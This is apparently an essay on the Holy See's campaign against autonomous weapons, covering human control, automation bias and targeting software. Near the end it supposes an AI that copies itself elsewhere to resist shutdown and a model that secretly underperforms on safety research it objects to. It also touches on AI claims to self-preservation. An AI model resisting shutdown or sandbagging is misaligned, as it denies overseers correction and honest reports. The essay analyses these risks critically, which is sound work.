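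The answer changes if the same system can fire at aircraft with crews. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths. The operators had followed an established practice of relying on the automated settings. Under the Holy See's wording, a person should have to approve firing at anything that may have people aboard. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction in its directive on autonomous weapons, which exempts supervised defences of ships and bases from a special senior review unless they select people as targets.

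However, human approval does not always help. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. A sensible rule would therefore allow an attack on an aircraft only when both the person and the machine agree.

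### Munitions that hunt for radars

The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that people who use autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what the weapons will strike. The operators of a Harpy at least know that it will attack a radar, but they do not know who will be near the radar.

The Harpy looks for radio signals, so the ban on weapons that "target human beings" probably does not cover it. Whether it is banned then depends on the words about accidental casualties. These closely resemble the proportionality rule in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, though the Holy See wrote "accidental" where the treaty has "incidental". The treaty's rule forbids an attack that "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life" if the loss would be excessive.

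If the two words mean the same thing, the ban broadly covers every autonomous weapon whose use will foreseeably kill anyone, including the radar's crew, as a side effect. If "accidental" has its ordinary meaning, the ban covers only weapons likely to kill by mistake, such as a Harpy that often mistook civilian radars for military ones.

The broad reading would forbid some attacks that are lawful now. Suppose an enemy air-defence radar stands near a farmhouse. A commander expects a radar-hunting munition to kill the crew of three and sees a one-in-ten chance that it will also kill the farmer. Existing law would probably permit the attack, because the crew are combatants and the risk to the farmer is small compared with the value of the target. If a treaty forbade it, she might shell the radar instead, which would put the farmer in more danger. She could also send a drone whose operator looks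 at the farm first, as the Holy See would presumably want, but the drone might not survive long near the radar.

The encyclical is stricter, since Leo forbids delegating lethal decisions to "opaque or automated processes". A defender of the Harpy could reply that the commander made the lethal decision when she launched it. This is fairly convincing if she has recent pictures of the area and the munition will strike within minutes, as a missile does when a pilot fires it at a radar that is already transmitting. It becomes less convincing the longer the munition circles, because people and vehicles move and her information goes out of date.

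Together, the two texts would therefore probably permit a short search for radars over open sea or an area that someone has recently checked, at least if the crew's deaths do not count as accidental. They would forbid a search lasting hours over a town. The treaty would have to state the limits on time and area, because the word "accidental" does not specify them.

### Drones that finish the strike alone

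Jamming has made a different kind of autonomy common in Ukraine. A pilot flies a small attack drone by video link and marks a target. If the link fails, onboard software keeps the target in view and steers the drone into it. An army under attack will not readily give up such guidance. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that it raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

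If the link fails when the drone is 400 metres from an armoured vehicle and flying at 20 metres a second, nobody can call it off for the next 20 seconds, even if the crew climbs out to surrender. The Holy See's prohibition would still allow the strike, because a person selected the target, which puts the drone outside the GGE's description of LAWS. The same reasoning applies if the pilot marked a single soldier on foot, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover many of the drones that kill people in Ukraine.

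In 2016 the Holy See's mission set a stricter standard, saying that a person must be able to switch off a robot's autonomous mode at any time, which is impossible once the link is lost. "Effective" control in the encyclical could mean the same. But a gunner cannot recall a shell either, and some shells stay in the air for more than 20 seconds. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the weapon can do anything other than what the pilot chose.

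By that test, the drone becomes unacceptable if it loses sight of the vehicle behind smoke and picks another that looks similar. The software has then selected a target, and if the new target is a person, the Holy See's ban clearly applies. The Pentagon set the same limit in 2012, when it barred certain semi-autonomous weapons that lose communications from attacking any target an authorised person had not already selected. Engineers can follow this rule by making the drone crash harmlessly when it loses its target. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance, because a drone that follows the rule may differ from one that doesn't only in its software.

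### Software that recommends people as targets

Some armies use software that searches phone records, surveillance images and other data for people who resemble known fighters. The software scores each person and recommends targets. An officer approves or rejects each recommendation, and a separate crew carries out any approved attack.

The Holy See's prohibition covers only LAWS, so it would not apply here, where a person approves each target, even though this at first seems to be exactly what the Holy See wants to ban. Oddly, the treaty would ban a munition that independently attacked one uniformed soldier in a desert but would not cover software that marked thousands of people for bombing in their homes, as long as somebody clicked on each name.

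The Holy See's other statements do apply. PCh24.pl reports that the working paper says nobody may reduce a human being to data or an algorithmic classification, and a score is such a classification. Leo's October appeal, as Silverman quotes it, concerned all "decisions affecting human life, freedom, and the use of force", whatever kind of machine is involved.

An officer who simply follows a score that nobody can explain to her fails the encyclical's requirement for human control because of the words "self-aware" and "opaque". The USCCB's summary of this requirement omits "opaque" and mentions only "automated processes". The software could pass more easily under that wording, because the last step is not automated. Leo's text would permit software that suggests whom to investigate, but would forbid its use where approval has become routine.

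### A thousand approvals

A routine approval may achieve little, as a calculation with hypothetical figures shows. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 people as targets and is wrong about 100 of them, and that the share of errors a reviewer catches depends on how long she has.

| Time for each person | Errors caught | Wrong people approved | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, everything approved | None | 100 | 5.6 hours |
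| 20 seconds, some attention | One in five | 80 | 5.6 hours |
| 10 minutes | Four in five | 20 | 167 hours |

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target can finish the list in a single shift, while one who spends ten minutes on each needs about 21 eight-hour shifts. An army in a hurry will be tempted to use the faster method, and either way it will record that a person approved every target.

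Now suppose engineers improve the software until only ten of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewer sees so few mistakes that she stops looking hard, and catches only one. The approved list now contains nine wrong people, down from 80. Anyone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths should welcome this. But the reviewer now has little effect on the result, preventing one error where she used to prevent 20. The Holy See would say that people had lost control even though the results improved, and on its understanding of control this is correct.

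Bystander deaths may account for more of the harm than misidentification. In the table's middle row, the reviewer approves attacks on 980 people if she rejects nobody wrongly. If each attack also kills two bystanders, 1,960 bystanders die, along with the 80 people the software misidentified. She is supposed to consider the bystanders within the same 20 seconds.

### Evidence from Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

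The illustration's figures of 20 seconds and one error in ten come from the best-known report on Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. The army reportedly knew from a sample that the system was wrong about one time in ten, and at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and called the system a database that helps analysts compare intelligence.

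Kahn and colleagues doubt part of this account. In a footnote citing a later newspaper investigation, they write that the claim that reviewers had only seconds was "likely incorrect". They think the way Israel used Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders were willing to accept. The footnote is not enough to disprove what officers said about their own work, but those officers spoke anonymously and may not have been typical.

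Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, the difficulty for the Holy See remains. A commander who accepts a system with one error in ten, and runs 1,000 names through it, has accepted about 100 mistakes before any reviewer starts work. Investigators could find out who made this decision, but the commander considered a percentage, not any of the people on the list. Giving the reviewers more time would reduce the mistakes, but it would not settle who may set such a threshold, or at what level.

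Evidence from elsewhere is mostly about speed. Ukraine uses the Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems to combine battlefield data and produce recommendations. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, a team of 20 in an American corps using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, the US command reportedly used Maven to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The command attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

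These reports show that AI has made targeting much faster, but we can't tell from speed alone how carefully anyone judged a target. Some of the time saved may have come from work that needed no judgement, such as copying coordinates between computers. To know whether officers kept control in Leo's sense, investigators would need to learn how long the officers spent on each recommendation and how many they rejected.

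### Experiments on automation bias

Whether a reviewer catches errors depends partly on psychology. Horowitz and Kahn tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft with help from either a human or an AI adviser. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave in the same way, a short training course could make matters worse by giving cautious beginners just enough knowledge to rely on the machine too much.

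In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it, and the researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person made an identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, which is encouraging because they receive training in AI and many will become officers. But the survey took about 12 minutes and earned them a tiny bonus in a course, so it cannot show how they would judge a name after reviewing hundreds of others on a night shift.

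Older results are mixed as well. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies of experts doing realistic work, which included all four that found none. Participants' carelessness may therefore explain some of the bias found in laboratories.

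Officers are experts with a stake in the result, which should help. Their incentives may still favour approval, because a commander is more likely to complain about a militant who escaped than about a stranger who died by mistake. Accurate software can be a problem too. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. That finding supports the illustration's assumption that a reviewer pays less attention as the software improves, though not the exact numbers.

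The experiments give the Holy See good reason to worry about formal approval, but they do not show that meaningful review is impossible. Training, time and incentives seem to matter, and an army can change all three.

### Three standards of control

Governments and scholars have proposed several standards for how much control is enough. Article 36's "meaningful human control" requires information, action and accountability for each attack. The Pentagon instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

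ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator* quotes an American government paper of March 2026 that says such judgement "does not require manual human control of the weapon system". Instead, the government paper wants people to take part more widely in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. This list omits whom the weapon will be used against, so a commander could satisfy it by launching a munition for a good reason, at a suitable time and place, without considering any particular target.

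In a 2018 article, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a third standard with two conditions. Under "tracking", a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the presence of a child is a reason not to fire, the system must hold its fire when a child is present. Under "tracing", what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and effects and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible.

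The standards give different answers for the four kinds of weapon.

| Weapon | Meaningful human control | Appropriate human judgment | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Acceptable if the crew knows what is nearby and can stop it | Acceptable | Acceptable if it holds fire for an airliner |
| Radar-hunting munition | Acceptable only briefly, over an area someone has checked | Acceptable if a commander chose the time and place well | Doubtful, because it cannot respond to a school beside the radar |
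| Drone that loses its link | Acceptable if the pilot chose the target | Acceptable on the same condition | Doubtful if it cannot break off for an ambulance |
| Software that recommends people | Unacceptable at 20 seconds each with no reasons given | Unclear, because "appropriate" sets no minimum | Unacceptable if nobody involved understands the scores |

Tracking and tracing explain well why a click is not enough, since the person who clicks may not understand the weapon at all. Balthasar (2026) argues in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds* that oversight must cover a system's whole life, not just the moment of attack. Tracking and tracing fit this argument too, because the person who understands the weapon may be an engineer who tested it two years earlier.

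But the account could also permit a weapon that chooses human targets by itself, which is what the Holy See most wants to forbid. A future weapon of this kind might recognise children, surrendering soldiers and ambulances more reliably than any soldier, and its designers might accept full responsibility for it. It could then meet both conditions. In answer, the Holy See distinguishes between responding correctly to a reason and understanding it. Catholic World Report quotes it as saying that machines "can make only calculations", while moral judgement involves "recognizing others as people".

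Progress in AI also makes the tracking condition easier to meet and the tracing condition harder. A trained neural network can respond to many more features of a scene than software with written rules, but fewer people can explain what it does. An army that wants to meet both conditions may have to accept a less capable weapon, much as Leo recommended in October.

### Is "meaningful" too vague for law?

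Critics say that "meaningful" is too vague for a treaty, because two honest commanders could disagree about whether a given form of control is meaningful. UNIDIR correctly replies that the law of war already contains undefined terms. Military lawyers apply the proportionality rule, for example, even though "excessive" has no numerical definition. But they have had decades of practice with that rule and almost none with human control.

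Vagueness is also a poor reason to prefer the American wording, since "appropriate" is at least as vague. The objection is strongest in criminal law, where a soldier should be able to know before she acts whether the act would be a crime. A treaty could avoid this problem by placing the general duty on governments and requiring them to give soldiers precise rules. Road traffic law similarly combines a general offence of careless driving with exact speed limits.

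For the four kinds of weapon, the precise rules might limit how long a munition may search, require a drone to abandon a target it has lost, or cap the number of people one officer may approve as targets in an hour. But if the law only required two minutes for each target, an officer could comply by looking at something else for two minutes before approving a name. The general duty would still be needed to make that a violation.

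Kahn and colleagues quote a more modest provision in the GGE's draft of May 2025, which asks states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Airport security services insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures their staff examine and record how many the staff notice. Armies could measure automation bias in a similar way, by adding invented or plainly civilian names to a reviewer's list, removing them before any attack, and counting how many she approved. If she approved nearly all of them, her control was not meaningful by any reasonable definition. Rejecting most of them would be weaker evidence that her control was meaningful, because it would show that she was paying attention to the files but not that she had judged whether each person's death was justified.

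## How close the campaign comes to concern about losing control of AI

The Holy See's worry about human control only partly overlaps with AI researchers' worry about losing control. A reviewer who approves every name on a test list has lost control of her part of the war, even though her software works as its makers intended. AI researchers who warn about losing control often mean a system that people can no longer correct or switch off. Newspapers tend to put the two worries together. Silverman reported Leo's October 2026 appeal for a ban on autonomous weapons alongside the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". The same article quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the danger of losing "control of the future to AI". The Holy See's worry predates both men's warnings.

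### Which kinds of loss the Holy See has addressed

People can lose control by delegating a decision, by using a system whose behaviour they did not foresee, or by building one that resists correction. The table compares the Holy See's main statements on weapons.

| Statement | Delegation | Unforeseen behaviour | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva mission, 2015 | Nobody can program a soldier's moral judgement | No robot comes with an assurance that it will never do what its user has forbidden | None |
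| Geneva mission, 2016 | A person must supervise the choice of target | People must know all the robot's possible behaviours | Only an off switch that works at any time |
| Holy See, August and December 2021 | People must supervise weapons adequately and meaningfully | Swarms behave partly at random | Only a rule that a weapon may not contradict its main purpose |
| Francis at the G7, 2024 | Machines choose, but only people decide | A few lines on AI programs that communicate with each other | None |
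| Leo's encyclical on weapons, 2026 | Control must be "self-aware" | Nobody may leave lethal decisions to "opaque" processes | None |
| Working paper, November 2026 | Officers may trust automated assessments too much | Opposing algorithms may escalate a conflict | None |

Delegation appears in every row. The Holy See has raised unforeseen behaviour less consistently. It did so most forcefully in 2015, when its mission based its whole case for a prohibition on that concern.

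The idea that machines might resist human control is almost absent from the campaign. The closest phrase comes from April 2015, when Tomasi warned that people could become "the slaves of their own inventions". But he was describing what might happen after people delegated their powers to machines, and he did not suggest that the machines would fight to keep those powers.

A machine that resisted correction would still break two of the rules in the table. Disabling its own off switch would violate the 2016 condition, and pursuing some other goal would violate the 2021 one. These rules prohibit such behavior, which is useful to a court. Engineers also need to test beforehand whether a system would interfere with the switch, for example by giving it a task in a sealed environment and letting it discover that a shutdown is coming. The Holy See's conditions for weapons include no test of this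 kind.

### The case for the campaign

Few, if any, other parts of the Vatican's work on AI have so long a record. Tomasi first spoke on the subject in November 2013, eight months before the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduced many general readers to the idea of uncontrollable AI. The Holy See has maintained its demand through a change of pope and several changes of ambassador. Francis repeated it at an AI ethics conference a month after his G7 speech, according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*. Archbishop Gallagher later took the call for a moratorium to the UN Security Council.

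The demands are also specific. A parliament can ratify a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a soldier who used one would break it. Any government can agree that AI should serve humanity, but nobody can tell afterwards whether it has kept that promise. The Holy See is also a party to the CCW, so it has the right to propose a text.

The Holy See's call for a moratorium also resembles the pause that some researchers want in the most advanced AI work. Governments normally let developers continue until somebody demonstrates harm, but both proposals would have developers stop until rules exist. The Holy See was asking for this in Geneva while most governments still regarded autonomous weapons as a matter for the future.

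The campaign comes closest to AI researchers' concerns when it deals with speed. In November 2026 the Holy See warned that opposing algorithms could escalate a conflict before anyone intervened. Between nuclear powers, such an escalation could become an irreversible catastrophe, which many definitions of loss of control are meant to cover.

One could argue that the talks in Geneva are a test of AI governance generally, and that the result so far is discouraging. If governments will not agree that a person must make the decision to kill, they may be even less willing to limit commercial systems that earn money and kill nobody. But rules for the most powerful civilian systems might be easier to agree on than rules for weapons, because only a few companies build those systems and governments most want to keep their freedom of action in defence.

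### A perfect weapon and a runaway port

An engineer worried about losing control of AI would have no complaint about a munition that attacked only enemy soldiers, held its fire when one surrendered, could be recalled by its commander at any moment, and made only the choices she would have made if she had been watching.

The Holy See would forbid even an obedient autonomous weapon. The weapon selects and attacks people, so it falls under the ban proposed in November 2026, and Tomasi argued in 2014 that compliance with the law would not be enough. In Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges moratorium on autonomous weapons at UN debate on AI*, Gallagher objects that such weapons "lack the unique human capacity for moral judgment", which applies whether or not the weapon obeys.

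The commander can take the decision back whenever she likes, whereas researchers who write about gradual delegation worry about the point at which people no longer can. A defender of the campaign could say that she has still lost control by delegating, because nobody considered the soldiers who died, and that fits the Holy See's own use of the word. But if leaving killing to a machine is wrong, it is wrong from the first day, while people can still take the decision back. The central objection is therefore about a duty to judge, and an army could fail in that duty while keeping full technical control of its weapons.

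The reverse case is a civilian system that escapes correction. A shipping company uses an AI system to run a container port and decides to replace it. Training has left the system with the goal of keeping containers moving, which a shutdown would interrupt. It copies itself to a supplier's computers and continues directing the cranes. The engineers try for nine days to remove it and fail. Nobody dies, but the company has lost control of the system.

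The treaty the Holy See wants would not apply, because the system is not a weapon and the CCW has no authority over ports. The same would be true if the system ran a hospital's electricity and patients died. Leo's wider rule against leaving irreversible decisions to machines might cover the hospital, but it comes from the encyclical and goes beyond what his diplomats have asked states to sign.

A ban on autonomous weapons could still help indirectly. An escaped AI system would be more dangerous if it could take over weapons that need no human operator, and a ban would leave fewer of them. The Geneva mission had a similar fear in 2015, that hackers might take over such weapons. The protection would be limited, though, because remotely piloted drones also receive their orders over a network, and a system that could hold on to a port might be able to forge those orders.

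Tomasi's 2015 formula combined lethal capacity with a possible loss of control. It fits neither the perfect munition, which is under control, nor the port system, which is out of control but not lethal. By November 2026 the Holy See had given priority to whether a weapon targets people, though its proposed ban on weapons likely to cause accidental casualties kept some of the older concern. In this respect, the campaign was closer in 2015 than it is now to AI researchers' worry about losing control.

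### What popes and Vatican departments have taught about AI in general

The existential-risk passage in *Antiqua et nova* mentions a threat to the survival of humanity, which is a larger danger than any considered in the campaign. The passage is also official teaching. But it takes up one paragraph of 117, attributes the worry to unnamed researchers, and leads to no demand beyond "serious attention".

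Future of Being Human's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an essay written when the Vatican's note appeared, compared the note with the International AI Safety Report of the same month. It listed "losing control over advanced systems" among the report's concerns, and gave the note's concerns as the erosion of truth, the commodification of intelligence and the "dehumanization of decision-making". This list fairly reflects the note's emphasis, and its last item describes a kind of delegation.

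The encyclical has more authority than the note and better explains why control is difficult. Leo's description of AI systems as "cultivated" and poorly understood applies equally to a drone, a chatbot and the software running a port. If engineers cannot explain what training has produced, they cannot rule out that it has produced an unwanted goal. Leo does not draw that conclusion in the passage on weapons, where his remedy is to keep people responsible for lethal decisions.

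Leo's own account of why he wrote the encyclical also concerns people more than machines. In a July 2026 message on Leo's behalf, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, gave "the loss of human agency in critical areas" as one reason, drawing on Leo's speech at the encyclical's presentation (Parolin, 2026). The "troubling voices" Leo mentioned in that speech had reached him in conversations with industry leaders, according to St. Louis Review's *Pope Leo XIV says AI must be ‘disarmed’ for humanity’s sake* (2026). Parolin's phrase covers both machines taking decisions from people and people no longer bothering to decide.

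Leo had a good opportunity to go further on 30 October 2026, when he made his appeal about autonomous weapons to a conference that the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, had organised with the Future of Life Institute. The institute wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. According to InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026), Leo told the participants that he thought they shared a certain unease about how AI was developing, and that people were not doing enough to move in the right direction. He added that people must, when necessary, reject some applications of AI.

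In his address, Leo XIV asked states to ban only autonomous weapons. For AI in general, he called for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability. Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* covers the address at some length and mentions no call to halt superintelligence. His examples of decisions that nobody should delegate were also familiar ones, such as putting a person on a list of suspects or in a border-control database.

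### Appeals written at meetings in the Vatican

The clearest statements about uncontrollable AI come from people the Vatican invited. On 12 September 2025, a group of experts presented *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal addressed to Leo, world leaders and "all People of Good Will". It says that "building uncontrollable systems or over-delegating decisions is morally unacceptable" and that the law must prohibit both. It would bar the development of superintelligence until the public has clearly consented and scientists widely agree that it can be done safely. It also says that AI must never make life-or-death decisions, whether in war, policing, border control, medicine or the courts.

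The appeal's wording fits the whole range of worries better than anything the diplomats have written, because a single sentence covers both the officer who approves targets without reading them and the port that nobody can shut down. The appeal also asks for a binding treaty and an independent institution with powers of enforcement. In LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), one of the drafters compares that institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency and imagines it inspecting large AI laboratories. The body that the Holy See proposed in 2021 was meant mainly to share technology.

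The appeal is not Church teaching, however. The Vatican's Fratelli Tutti Foundation launched the project, and the group met in rooms belonging to St Peter's Basilica during a meeting on human fraternity, but it described itself as an independent roundtable. According to LeggeZero, its members included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. They argued over commas and the meaning of "superintelligence". The appeal asks the pope for moral leadership, so it appears to be a request for him to answer, and Catholics have no duty to accept it just because the group met at St Peter's.

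Forty days later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Benanti did sign it. Hardin's (2026) *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the organisers' own account, lists him as "Papal AI Advisor", and a news agency report carried by SpaceDaily also names him as a supporter. The statement would lift the prohibition only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The ten words from "scientific" onward also appear in the September appeal. Tegmark and Benanti were involved in both texts, so the overlap is probably not a coincidence, but this doesn't show which text the wording was first written for.

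Benanti advises the pope, but he signed as an individual, and his signature does not commit the Holy See. His article *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* makes many of the same demands as the September appeal, including the one for scientific consensus and public consent. Its title presents these demands as the Church's thinking, although a mixed group of scientists, entrepreneurs and activists had agreed on them around a table.

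The same caution applies to the Rome Declaration of July 2026. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) opposes "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems with no person involved, unless people have the means to monitor and halt it. It also asks governments and companies to make it possible to coordinate a slowdown of the most advanced AI development. Requiring a way to halt the process comes very close to a rule against losing control through an AI system's resistance, since a system that blocked the halt would violate the requirement.

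The Vatican hosted this assembly in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates and about 20 leading AI researchers among the 200 participants, and calls the Church a "moral convenor". The participants adopted the text, and the Vatican's hosting does not imply that it endorses every clause. According to Religion Watch, Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the vicar general of Rome, insisted in a speech there that no machine belongs at the centre of decisions about humanity's survival.

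The texts that deal most directly with uncontrollable AI have the least authority. Bringing these researchers together still matters, because the physicist Brian Schmidt was probably right that few other hosts could have done it. A pope could adopt the September appeal's position on superintelligence at any time, but for now the weapons campaign is the only one of these efforts in which the Holy See itself asks governments to prohibit a kind of AI system.

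### Are machines only tools?

In October Leo said that machines are "tools, not persons". Some people who worry about AI think this language leads the Church to underestimate the danger. Ordinary tools have no goals, and nobody tests whether they will resist being switched off. Officials who think of AI this way will look for bad users and neglect the possibility that the system itself behaves badly.

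The Holy See's own statements offer some evidence for this. Zengarini quotes Putzer telling the Review Conference in 2021 that "only humans are able to see the results of their actions" and to understand cause and effect. If that were true, losing control of an AI system through its resistance would be nearly impossible, because the system could not protect itself from a shutdown without in some way predicting that the shutdown would stop its work. But AI agents now carry out long tasks in which each step depends on the result of the last, so they can track causes and effects well enough for practical purposes. Putzer based a prediction about what machines can do on a belief about what they are, and the prediction was wrong.

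Benanti comes close to the same mistake when he contrasts the human "divine spark" with computation. He also thinks that no program is likely to produce subjective experience. He may be right, but a chess program presumably experiences nothing and still blocks nearly every plan its opponent makes. A reader puts the objection well in a comment below the article: even if people have souls and AI systems do not, we do not know exactly what souls do, so we cannot infer from this difference what an AI system will be unable to do.

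But "tool" can also express a demand instead of a description. Benanti writes that AI must remain a tool and never become a master. There would be no reason to demand this if AI could not become anything else. The September appeal uses the word in the same way, and several of the scientists best known for warning about uncontrollable AI helped write it. Evidently they saw no conflict between calling AI a tool and wanting to stop the development of systems that would not behave like one.

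Leo's own reason for the remark was legal. He opposed proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood because an injured person might then face "a faceless entity" instead of a company to sue. Denying AI systems personhood could also make people safer, because a company that believes its system is property can switch it off without hesitating. If the port system were a legal person, its lawyers might ask a court to stop the engineers from deleting it. LeggeZero raises this possibility, noting that an AI's right to its own preservation could conflict with the rights of the people around it.

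That argument depends on the belief being true. Two of the comments on Benanti's article object that nobody knows enough about AI systems to rule out in advance that they could have interests. If a future system could suffer, deleting it might wrong it, and the convenience of believing otherwise would not excuse it. But even then people might be justified in shutting down a system that threatened them, as they are in stopping a dangerous person.

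The word "tool" still needs qualification. Suppose a company gives an AI model two equally difficult coding tasks. One is safety research that involves teaching another model to evade monitoring, and the other is meant to make AI more capable. Training has left the model with an ethical objection to the first task, so it does that task badly and doesn't disclose that it has done so.

Such a model would not have escaped anyone's control, and its behaviour would not be evidence that it was a person. But it would differ from an ordinary tool such as a drill, which works the same way whatever its owner is building. The example bears on Leo's hope that engineers can instil good values in AI "as far as possible". If a system refuses openly, its operators can argue, change the task or use something else, but they lose those options if it secretly does poor work, even if the same values lie behind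 both.

One can therefore accept Leo's sentence as a claim about who bears responsibility and still take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. The sentence becomes dangerous when someone uses it to predict behaviour, as Putzer did with a similar idea. Francis had already seen part of this problem when he qualified the same word at the G7.

### Which demands apply beyond weapons

Leo's requirement that people be able to reconstruct how a decision was made applies to any AI system that does consequential work. In October he extended it himself, asking that people be able to examine and challenge decisions about developing and using AI. But records of single decisions would not expose a model that secretly does poor work on some tasks, because any one poor result could be an ordinary failure. The pattern would appear only if someone gave the model matched tasks and compared the results.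 For general AI, traceability would have to include such experiments as well as logs.

The demand for time for moral judgement applies only partly to AI agents. An agent that manages a company's computers might take 50,000 actions a day. At one minute each, reviewing them all would take 833 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. If only one action in 500 is irreversible, such as deleting the sole copy of a file, there are 100 to review, and two people could spend nearly ten minutes on each. That is a sensible use of Leo's principle. But at this volume, software will probably have to identify the irreversible actions, so the company would still be delegating the decision about which actions people review.

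The campaign comes closest to AI researchers' worries when it rejects systems whose behavior cannot be foreseen. When Leo expressed a preference in October for reliable systems over unpredictable ones, he did not limit it to weapons. Applied strictly, the principle would rule out most advanced AI, because developers cannot fully predict how a newly trained model will behave. A workable version would require more predictability from systems that could do more damage. A translation program could be allowed to surprise its developers occasionally, but a system that runs a power grid or designs its own successor should have to meet a much higher standard before anyone switches it on.

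The mission's off switch from 2016 also applies to concern about losing control of AI. People must be able to stop the system, and they must also have evidence that it will not interfere when they try. The mission did not need this second requirement for the robots of 2016. The Rome Declaration comes close to it by demanding means to monitor and halt self-improving AI.

Other parts of the campaign have little use outside war. A ban on targeting people does not help with a system that has no targets. Most civilian work does not need a conscience behind each decision, since nobody is wronged when software alone decides which crane should lift a container. A chain of responsibility is worth having everywhere, but it mainly settles who must answer for harm and pay for it. If people permanently lost control of a powerful system, there might be no court left to hold anyone responsible.

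A moratorium on superintelligence would also need a different condition for ending. The Holy See wants states to stop developing autonomous weapons until they agree on a treaty, which makes sense when the problem is the lack of a rule. But there is no reliable method of controlling superintelligence, and governments cannot create one by signing a treaty. This is why the October 2025 statement tied the end of its prohibition to scientific consensus and public support. Russell, who signed it, denied that it was a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense and, as Hardin quotes him, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".
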